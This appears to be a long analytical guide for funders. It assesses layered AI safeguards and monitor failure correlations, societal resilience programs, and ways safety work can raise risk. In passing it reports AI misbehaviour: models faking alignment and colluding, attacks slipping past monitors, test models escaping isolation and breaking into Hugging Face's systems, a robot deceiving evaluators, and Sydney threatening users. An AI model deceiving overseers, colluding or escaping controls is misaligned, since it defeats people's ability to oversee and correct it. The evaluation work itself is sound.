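Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider how far the lessons of software reliability apply to deliberate attack. They think probability is still the right tool, since the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do, although the estimates will depend heavily on expert judgment. They also think that claims of independence are rarely if ever correct, and that even two systems that share only their inputs will tend to fail together.

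They still favor diversity, because combinations of different programs were much more reliable on average than single ones. They also note that safeguards can do better than independence. Two that always fail in different circumstances would never fail together, however often each fails by itself. Designers can get closer to this by making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For a laboratory, that would mean collecting the attacks its current monitors miss and building the next safeguard to catch those, even if it is poor at everything else.

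### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents saying they intend to use defense in depth, according to Foom, a science journalism website. But Leonard Dung, a philosopher, told the site that there had not been much systematic thinking about what this means for AI. He was surprised that he and Florian Mai, a machine learning researcher, were the ones to do it.

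Dung and Mai chose seven alignment techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The others are less familiar:

- AI feedback replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings by an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
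- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, training teaches an AI to do what they achieve together, and the process repeats.

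They then asked whether each technique is prone to seven general failure modes. Developers may be unable or unwilling to bear a technique's "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. Capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may start pretending to be aligned early in training. AIs may collude with each other. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave in many other areas (emergent misalignment). Checking an answer may be about as hard as producing one. Good behavior in training may generalize in dangerous ways.

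The table gives their published verdicts. "Prone" means the condition creates a real chance of failure, and a dash means it does not.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| AI feedback | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
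| Weak-to-strong | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | Unclear | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | – | – | – | – | Prone |

The three training methods in the first rows have nearly the same weaknesses because they all add feedback to a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and assume that the feedback is good. AI feedback has every weakness of human feedback and is also prone to collusion, so adding it covers none of the seven conditions that human feedback leaves open. This is worrying for laboratories, because these methods fit most easily into current practice.

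Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Debate might expose early deception that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering might still work when AIs collude or when their answers are hard to check. Both are prone to dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai think combining them could be a large opportunity and call for more research on adding debate to ordinary training. They admit that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. If it is too expensive to use, only representation engineering is left.

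The text and table in Dung and Mai's paper disagree in places. The text says that AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as free of both. A later passage names only debate and Scientist AI as resistant to early deception, which supports the text. The text also calls high capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table lists it as "unclear". These mismatches were in the 2025 preprint and remain in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

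The disputed entries affect one of the conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four and Scientist AI has at least two, so neither has fewer than representation engineering. The cheap methods are similar whether or not the disputed entries are right.

A larger limitation is that the entries are the judgment of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. The table has no probabilities, so it can't supply a value for β. Two techniques that are both "prone" to a condition might each fail 5 percent of the time when that condition occurs, or every time. Counting the entries also gives all seven conditions equal weight, although an evaluator may think some far more likely than others.

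Dung and Mai cover only methods that try to make the model aligned. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and other controls that limit the harm from a misaligned model. They consider these controls promising parts of a defense in depth because they differ so much from alignment methods. The table is therefore of little help in judging how well a laboratory's full set of safeguards would work. An evaluator can still use the table by adding a row for each safeguard the laboratory uses and a column for each condition that might defeat it.

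### Measurements from 2026

Several researchers have since measured how often AI safeguards and AI models fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied five gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

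The rules missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4 percent of the time, and they did so 1.3 percent of the time. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent would both have missed 1.1 percent if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2 percent. In the common-cause model, that corresponds to a β of about 0.46, meaning that close to half of each judge's failures would come from a cause shared with the other.

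Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Any two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together as only about 1.65. The rules combined with one judge counted as about 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company, so a laboratory can't assume that buying a second monitor from a competitor gives it a second independent layer.

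These figures count an action as missed if a judge only referred it to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 9.8 percent by this count but would be 1.4 percent if referrals counted as catches. The lower figure is appropriate only for a laboratory with people who will review the referrals in time.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to show that they are independent. Also, nobody in the study was trying to defeat the gates. On a set of actions from another team, where every gate missed most of the dangerous cases, the combination of rules and a judge was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

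Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, weakly aligned language model and ran automated attacks intended to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. One of the seven, a separate model trained to recognize harmful content, stopped nearly everything in the main test. The other six were much weaker, so they are more informative about the effects of layering.

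Attacks succeeded against the best of those six 65 percent of the time. Based on which requests had defeated all six separately, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected the combination to fail 47 percent of the time. When they attacked the combination, it failed 57 percent of the time, which was less than half of the expected improvement. They also tried four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

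Differences in how hard the requests were to get through accounted for about 71 percent of the correlation among the six. Some requests got through easily whatever safeguard was in place. The strong safeguard's failure rate also depended on the method of attack. It let through 3 percent of requests under the first method and 19 percent under the second, even though the second had a thirtieth of the search budget. So the probability p in the common-cause model, like β, is not a fixed property of a safeguard.

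Layering also led to more refusals of harmless requests than tests of single safeguards showed. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Few users would accept such a system. A laboratory that loosened the settings to make it usable would have to measure the protection again.

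Knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together isn't enough to determine how often a larger group does. Suppose that four kinds of attack are equally common and that a laboratory has three safeguards. In one case, the first kind gets past all three, and each of the other kinds gets past a different one. In another case, the first kind gets past none, and each of the others gets past a different pair. In both cases, each safeguard misses half of the attacks and any two both miss the same quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

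Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent. No system that chooses among the models' answers, such as by voting, could have scored above 94.8 percent on the full set. With only 17 such problems the estimate is rough, and solving mathematics is different from detecting sabotage. But a laboratory that plans to have many AI models check each other's work should measure how often they are all wrong, because it can't work that out from the number of models or the average overlap between pairs.

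### When a weaker safeguard is worth more

A new safeguard matters only when the others have failed, so an evaluator should compare candidates by how often they hold in those cases. Suppose a laboratory's existing safeguards all fail together 10 percent of the time. One candidate fails 10 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time when the others have failed. A second candidate fails 40 percent of the time whatever the others do. Adding the first would reduce the risk that every safeguard fails from 10 percent to 8 percent, while adding the second would reduce it to 4 percent. The second removes three times as much risk even though it fails four times as often in ordinary tests.

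Yang compared adding a fourth judge to a group of three with adding a set of rules instead. The four possible groups of three judges missed 98 dangerous actions in total, counting an action once for each group that missed it. The fourth judge caught 22 of these and the rules caught 86, even though the rules alone missed slightly more actions than the average judge. Adding patterns for cloud systems to the rules cut their own miss rate by a fifth, but caught no more of the 98.

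For a funder, this supports Dung and Mai's advice to favor techniques with unusual failure modes. The advice applies most strongly when several good safeguards already exist and overlap heavily. A laboratory with no safeguards should start with the one that works best against the threat, since there is nothing yet for it to overlap with.

The rule fails when the unusual method is too weak. In the example above, the second candidate is better only if it fails less than 80 percent of the time. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself. It caught 9 of the 98, fewer than the extra judge did. Even if it had been completely independent of the judges, it would have caught only about 14 on average.

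A method can also become too weak when conditions change. Yang's 174 rules missed about 6 percent of the dangerous actions in two of the three collections, but 53 percent in the third, which covered areas, such as cloud systems, that the rules were not written for. An evaluator should therefore use the method's expected performance in conditions where the other safeguards are likely to fail, which may be very different from the conditions its developers tested.

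A low chance of adoption can outweigh the benefit of unusual failure modes. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and think private companies are unlikely to accept that. If Scientist AI would stop 60 percent of the catastrophes that get past everything else, but had only a 5 percent chance of adoption, it would reduce the remaining risk by an expected 3 percent. A conventional method that stopped only 10 percent but had an 80 percent chance of adoption would reduce it by 8 percent. On these figures, Scientist AI would need more than about a 13 percent chance of adoption to be the better choice. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it because they face less commercial pressure.

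## Judging measures that protect society instead of changing the AI

Monitoring and better training protect people only from the AI systems they are applied to. A criminal can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, or use one whose developer never added any. Societal resilience measures make a harmful use less likely to succeed, limit the damage if it does, or shorten the recovery, all without changing the model.

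### Where a measure can interrupt the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a disaster into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety work acts on the first two stages. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean taking those two as given and acting on the other three.

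Measures that protect society can work through avoidance, which makes dangerous uses of AI rarer; defense, which makes those uses less likely to succeed; or remedy, which reduces the damage afterward. The table applies these terms to two threats.

| Type | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Controls on laboratory equipment and materials | Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad |
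| Defense | Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air | Fixing flaws in the hospital's software |
| Remedy | Early detection and medical treatment | Backup power and practice in restoring systems |

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. If each type of measure cuts its own factor by a third, about 30 percent of the harm remains, since (2/3)^3 is about 0.3. More will remain if attackers switch to less protected targets.

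Bernardi and colleagues expected safeguards inside models to become less adequate as AI got cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can't easily supervise every developer once there are thousands. These safeguards also block good uses, since a model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

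Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, measuring whether it worked, and then starting again. They admit this can be slow. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and some harms from AI might become irreversible before anyone completes the first round.

Later work has tried to assess how well prepared particular societies are. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, because tests of a model before release poorly predict the harm it will do in use. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky conclude in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks.

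### Biosecurity: finding a new pathogen within three days

SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* describes a measure for which the steps from funding to results are unusually clear. SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for new diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Tests for known pathogens can miss a pathogen engineered to differ from all of them.

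The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to help it get usable results three days after taking a sample instead of fourteen. Over a year, SecureBio also plans to extend its nasal swab program to three more cities, raise its weekly sequencing to 80 billion pairs of genetic readings, and hire outsiders to look for ways to evade its detection system. It expects most of the extra speed to come from better transport, automation and data processing, with little new research. Its laboratory already has the capacity for the extra sequencing but can't afford the supplies. There therefore seems to be good reason to expect the money to speed up detection.

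The benefit of raising the alarm eleven days sooner depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose 1,000 people have caught it when SecureBio collects the first detectable sample, and infections double every four days. There would be about 11,000 infections after fourteen days, and about 1,700 after three. If infections doubled every eight days, the faster system would cut the number at the time of the alarm by a factor of 2.6 instead of 6.7.

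An early alarm saves lives only if someone acts on it. Officials have to believe the result, find the infected people, slow the spread and distribute protective equipment or treatments. If they need three weeks to agree on a response, they lose most of the benefit of the eleven days. SecureBio's grant pays for the alarm, so an evaluator should ask who is preparing the response.

Much of this chain can be tested before a pandemic. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* presents a statistical method for estimating how sensitive wastewater sequencing is. Sensitivity and the delay together give the best single measure of success, the number of people who would be infected when the alarm goes off. Outsiders could also add the genetic sequence of an imaginary engineered virus to SecureBio's data without warning the analysts, and count how often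 the analysts raise the alarm within three days. A second exercise could start with the alarm and time health officials' response.

SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take far more money. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the federal government spend up to $100 million a year on building a national system that gives results in one or two days, which it says could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the system would prevent $200 billion of damage in a severe outbreak, spending $100 million a year is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an outbreak is above 0.05 percent. That calculation attributes the whole benefit of the response to the system that gives the warning. But it also counts natural outbreaks, so the system could be worth its cost even if nobody ever uses AI to make a pathogen.

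### Cyber defense: fixing flaws before attackers find them

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains the reasoning. It describes a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Defenders with the best models can look for weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available.

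The money prevents harm only if the models find real flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, somebody writes a fix that works, and the hospital or water company installs it before an attack. Subsidized models mostly speed up finding the flaws. A small utility with one overworked technician may have trouble installing the fixes, which is presumably why the program also offers training and support.

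The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of success. Even the number fixed can mislead, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a hospital has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each. The attacker then has an 88 percent chance of getting in. If the hospital fixes 15 of the flaws, that chance is still 41 percent, so fixing three quarters of the flaws cuts the risk by only about half.

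The hospital could also practice restoring its systems. The next table supposes that this would shorten an outage from ten days to two.

| Preparation | Attack succeeds | Length of outage | Expected outage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 10 days | 8.8 days |
| Fix 15 flaws | 41% | 10 days | 4.1 days |
| Practice recovery | 88% | 2 days | 1.8 days |
| Both | 41% | 2 days | 0.8 days |

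On these invented numbers, practicing recovery helps more than fixing most of the flaws, though it would do nothing about stolen patient records. Recovery may also matter more as AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. *Altman's warning on AI bugs marks a cyber defense threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stanford students in October that defenders can no longer just patch all the bugs. OpenAI also lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have persisted for decades.

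Without waiting for a disaster, a funder can measure how long a typical hospital takes to install a fix after someone finds the flaw, how often hired attackers get in, and how long the hospital takes to restore its services in a drill. The hired attackers should use the strongest AI that criminals could get, because a hospital that stops more of last year's attacks may still be less safe than it was if this year's attackers are much better.

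### How different organizations approach resilience

The grant to SecureBio comes from a much larger program. In Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation names four areas to start with:

- preventing engineered pandemics
- protecting the world's critical systems from cyberattack
- making AI models safe and keeping them under human control
- understanding how AI affects young people

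The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants when Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the essay. It expected to spend over $1 billion in the following year, but according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, that sum covers life sciences, jobs and economic impact, and programs it had yet to announce, as well as resilience. It also plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and life sciences together.

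Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire departments, building codes, insulated wires and independent testing. The comparison shows how much societies can do to reduce a danger without changing its source. But AI, unlike fire, could look for gaps in the safeguards. Societies also had centuries or decades to learn from fires and electrocutions, and Zaremba acknowledges that AI leaves less time.

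The program is also broader than adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because its third area includes alignment research, which changes the AI. An evaluator measuring how much money goes to protecting society from whatever AI exists should leave that research out. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since Bernardi and colleagues list making AI systems act as people wish among the defenses against losing control to AI decision-makers.

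The Societal Resilience Team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts with evidence about how people use AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first priorities as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team chose risks that current or near-term systems could cause and that it thought it could track and reduce. It maps where people use AI, measures who is vulnerable, monitors changes, tests possible remedies and funds outside research.

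This makes AISI's results easier to check than most. Banks can count fraud losses every month, which no one can do for pandemics that an alarm prevented. The same criterion may discourage the team from working on rare catastrophes, which are the hardest harms to track. The OpenAI Foundation starts with larger threats and funds defenses against them, so its benefits could be much greater but will be harder to demonstrate.

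Brian Jackson (2026) makes a more commercial argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published in July 2026. He expects frequent "normal AI accidents", a term adapted from Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems inevitably have accidents, however good their safety devices are. Jackson argues that a company or country that handles such accidents well can overtake one that got advanced AI first.

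In his illustration, the latecomer has 5 percent lower costs from accidents and disruption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 98. The leader gains 2 a year. The latecomer has costs of about 93 and gains almost 7 a year, so if it starts five years later, it catches up in total gains about two years after starting. This result depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the leader's costs were 20 instead of 98, the same 5 percent reduction would raise the yearly gain only from 80 to 81, and catching up would take centuries.

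Jackson recommends that people keep some savings where their AI agent can't reach them, and that firms limit how fast agents can act and be able to shut them off. Jackson also recommends that power grid operators keep a way to run the grid without AI. Having that backup also reduces the risk of correlated failure, since a utility that depends on one AI model both to run its network and to defend it could lose both functions at once.

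The argument matters for adoption because it gives firms a selfish reason to pay for resilience. But Jackson notes that a firm may not bother to protect itself if its careless neighbors can still bring it down. He also sets aside human extinction and studies futures between abundance and catastrophe, so his case for resilience is not evidence that it would stop the worst outcomes.

*Building global resilience to AI risks*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises philanthropists, addresses those outcomes directly. The charity wants to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity. It suggests developing ways to shut down dangerous systems quickly, training officials to resist manipulation by AI, making containment plans, and keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control. It gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a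 think tank, to study how the US government could notice and respond to dangerous AI.

### Whether resilience is neglected

Founders Pledge also claims that resilience has fewer funders than preventing unsafe deployment does. It wrote its essay before the OpenAI Foundation started its program, whose first $130 million is more than 800 times the grant to the think tank. The claim may still be true of the measures Founders Pledge has in mind, because none of the Foundation's four areas is specifically about emergency shutdown or training officials to resist manipulation.

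In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan favor a broad set of defenses against AI risk, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. They have founded a research organization, STABL, that will study resilience among other things.

Their view rests on two expectations. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning the leading companies' models or restricting access to them can't be enough. They also expect human and organizational change, more than AI capability, to determine how fast society is transformed, which would leave time to reform institutions and build defenses. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome all such obstacles and people who want to protect existing institutions from any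 change.

It is hard to establish whether resilience is the most neglected defense. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observes that preparing society gets a tiny fraction of what goes into making AI more capable. Alignment also gets a tiny fraction, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two is more neglected. Climate policy has better figures, such as an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change. Anyone making a similar estimate for AI would have to decide whether to count ordinary spending on cybersecurity and public health, and that choice could greatly change the result.

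The formula for marginal contribution depends on whether someone else would pay for the particular measure in time, so a funder doesn't need the overall figure. Large companies can buy their own cyber defenses, as Zaremba points out, so the Foundation plans to concentrate on organizations with less money. Another million dollars for software security would probably change little at a bank, but at rural hospitals it might pay for work that nobody else would do.

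### What resilience can do against a superintelligence

The main objection is that these defenses would do little against a misaligned superintelligence, because it would adapt to them. It could study the defenses before acting and, like any informed adversary, would choose an attack they miss. It might also invent a method that nobody had thought of. Society can't learn from an attack and adapt its defenses if it doesn't survive the first one.

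Supporters can reply that resilience doesn't depend on the cause of the harm. Cleaner air slows a virus whether it came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI. Founders Pledge makes this argument and adds that preparing for disasters would also help with nuclear war and natural pandemics. Cyber defenses already have to deal with misaligned AI. During OpenAI's own security tests in 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better security at Hugging Face could have stopped the models without improving their alignment.

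Many dangerous systems will be weaker than a superintelligence, and a higher takeover threshold can stop them. Against stronger systems, it only gives society more time. That would be an extra year if AI takes a year to improve from the old threshold to the new one, but it might be a week if AI is rapidly improving itself by then.

The two-stage model used earlier for AI control can also be applied to resilience. Suppose that early AI systems and human misuse of AI create a combined 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and that superintelligence creates another risk later. The table shows how much each of two possible effects of resilience would add to humanity's chance of surviving both risks.

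| Later risk | Removing a tenth of the early risk | Removing a hundredth of the later risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 points | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 0.05 points | 0.86 points |

An optimist about superintelligence has good reason to support resilience even if it is useless against superintelligence. For a pessimist, the value of resilience depends almost entirely on whether it is useless against superintelligence or merely weak. Removing one hundredth of a 90 percent risk would be worth about 17 times as much as removing a tenth of the early risk. But the evidence for even that small effect is thin, because drills and hired attackers can only show how well a hospital resists today's AI, not something far more capable. A pessimist should therefore favor the measures most likely to slow a superintelligence down or delay its creation, which may not be the ones that do best in tests.

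It also matters whether one believes serious danger will come with warnings. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think recent events support their hypothesis of continuity, because agents that went out of control were bad at hiding their tracks and the public learned of them while they were still far from causing serious harm. They propose building defenses against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and reject the assumption that rogue AI brings an endless list of risks.

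The incidents show that some warnings arrive early. They are weaker evidence about the future, because people catch the clumsy agents, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Even a continuous trend can be too fast for a defense that takes five years to build.

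People also disagree about whether evaluators should imagine a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and they expect institutions and slow adoption to limit what it does. Their argument is more persuasive for beneficial uses than for attacks. A new drug has to pass clinical trials and win over doctors, but an AI that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't need anyone's approval. Physical limits are more reliable. An attacker needs materials and equipment to release a pathogen, however clever the AI that designed it, so an evaluator who doubts that institutions will slow an attack can still value controls on those supplies.

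Finally, resilience is more valuable if defenders can stay ahead of attackers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders the most advanced models before similar ones become widespread. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the leaders, so a hospital that needs a year to install fixes gets little from the head start. Comparing the length of the head start with the time needed to install fixes, for each kind of essential service, would show where more money for finding flaws can help and where it should go to installing fixes and recovery instead.

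## Looking for ways the agenda could raise risk

A safeguard can work as its developers describe and still raise total risk, because people change their behavior once they have it. The formula for marginal contribution can't show this, since none of its five inputs can be negative. An evaluator has to estimate the harm separately and subtract it.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways in which alignment work can do harm:

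- It may speed up progress in AI capabilities more than progress in safeguards.
- It may give people a false sense of security, so that they neglect other precautions.
- It may make a system safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for society. They call this the "dangerous valley".
- It may make AI more obedient to a "bad principal", meaning someone who controls the system and wants to misuse it.

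They still expect alignment funding to be highly beneficial if funders guard against these problems.

### Relaxing other precautions

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer. Suppose human reviewers catch half of the attacks hidden in AI-written code, and a new monitor independently catches 60 percent. Together they catch 80 percent. If the laboratory then dismisses the reviewers to save money, it catches only 60 percent, so the monitor has added 10 percentage points instead of 30. If the monitor caught only 40 percent in real use, the laboratory would catch fewer attacks than it did with the reviewers alone.

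People may also misjudge how much safer the agenda makes AI. Guest and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled human evaluators by placing its hand between the object and the camera. AIs could similarly mislead a lab by producing research that is plausible but wrong.

A method can also work well on current models and lead people to expect it to work on later ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make it less blatantly misaligned, but that the world may be better off because Microsoft didn't. The episode made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm, and the same methods might not have worked on more capable systems.

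### The dangerous valley

Suppose companies run 100 AI systems, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.5 percent. A new safeguard halves the risk from each system, and companies respond by running 300, which raises the total risk to about 13.9 percent. The total would have fallen only if companies had run fewer than about 200 systems.

A developer may have good commercial reasons to expand like this, because it keeps much of the profit from a release but would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. In the next table, a company gains $10 billion by releasing a system, and society as a whole gains $50 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, including $100 billion for the company.

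| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | –$6 billion | No | 0 |
| 8% | $2 billion | Yes | –$750 billion |
| 4% | $6 billion | Yes | –$350 billion |
| 0.4% | $9.6 billion | Yes | $10 billion |

The company releases the system if the risk is below 10 percent, but the release benefits society only if the risk is below 0.5 percent. The valley is the range between those two figures. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 16 to 8 percent costs society $750 billion in expectation, because the company would otherwise have withheld the system. Halving the risk again, to 4 percent, saves $400 billion, because the company would release the system at either level of risk.

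Partial agendas are especially exposed to this problem because, by definition, they leave some risk. Guest and colleagues recommend licenses, which would let a regulator block a release that is profitable but too dangerous. They also recommend better protection against theft of AI models, so that fewer people can decide to deploy one.

To know whether a safeguard raises or lowers total risk, an evaluator would have to measure:

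- how much it lowers the risk in the places where people will use it
- how many more systems developers run, or how much more access they give them, because of it
- how dangerous the additional uses are compared with the old ones
- what people would have used instead

The last two can reverse the result. If the 200 additional systems in the first example run power grids and each has a 0.15 percent risk even with the safeguard, the total risk rises to about 30 percent. But if the additional systems replace 200 from careless competitors that each have a 0.1 percent risk, the total falls from about 26 percent to about 14 percent.

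Before adopting a safeguard, a laboratory can write down which uses it would approve with the safeguard and which it would approve without it. A year later, an evaluator can compare that list with the uses the laboratory has approved.

Developers may also respond to better safety research by working faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They start with half of their computing power in capability research and a 75 percent risk. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and they kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share for capability research to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases with more productive safety research, racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in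 risk.

So in this model safety research still helps, but by about a third less than it seems to. If the same were true of the monitoring project, its estimated marginal contribution would fall from 0.075 percentage points to about 0.05. The inputs are judgments about one scenario, and the model covers how fast laboratories work but not which systems they release, so it doesn't rule out the dangerous valley.

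Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower it to about 4 percent.

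### Obedience to a bad principal

A government that wanted to use AI for mass surveillance would benefit from alignment research because the AI would do the job better and be less likely to cause an accident that hurt the government. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the effect of alignment work on misuse as an empirical question, so an evaluator has to ask who could get hold of a particular method and what they would do with it.

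Methods that shape what a model says are the most obvious danger. The same kind of training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon could also stop it from mentioning a massacre that a government wants people to forget. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, though it opposes stopping their research, because misaligned AI is dangerous too.

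*Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving anyone fine control over the AI's behavior, and mentions AI control as a promising source of such methods. A monitor that only detects escape attempts would be little use to a censor, but it could still help a dictator who otherwise wouldn't trust his AI systems with work that people would refuse to do.

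### Kulveit's case against AI control

In March 2025 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *AI control may increase existential risk* that control could do harm by preventing useful warnings. He thinks that control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well, but that if alignment is going badly, control mostly prevents moderate-sized incidents and makes it more likely that the first serious failure is a full takeover.

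He reasons that society is already hard to take over. An AI that tried to overthrow the Chinese government, for example, would meet heavy resistance. So most of the AIs that control measures stop would have failed without them, but in public, and the scare would have prompted a stronger response. If a laboratory stops the AI first, he expects the laboratory to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed. He calls this a guess, not an airtight argument.

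Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the general form of this argument with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so refusing is kinder. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and a more powerful AI would do more damage, a safeguard that only delays the failure makes it worse.

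Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that there will be a failure and want to limit the harm, for example by making society more resilient. Holists look beyond the first failure, for example to what people learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues think all three face serious difficulties, partly because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people.

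But as they acknowledge, the argument stops working at a height from which any fall would be fatal, since climbing higher can't make the fall any worse. It therefore counts most against controlling weak AIs and hardly at all against controlling one that could already destroy humanity. It also assumes that the climb continues, whereas developers could use the delay to find a way down.

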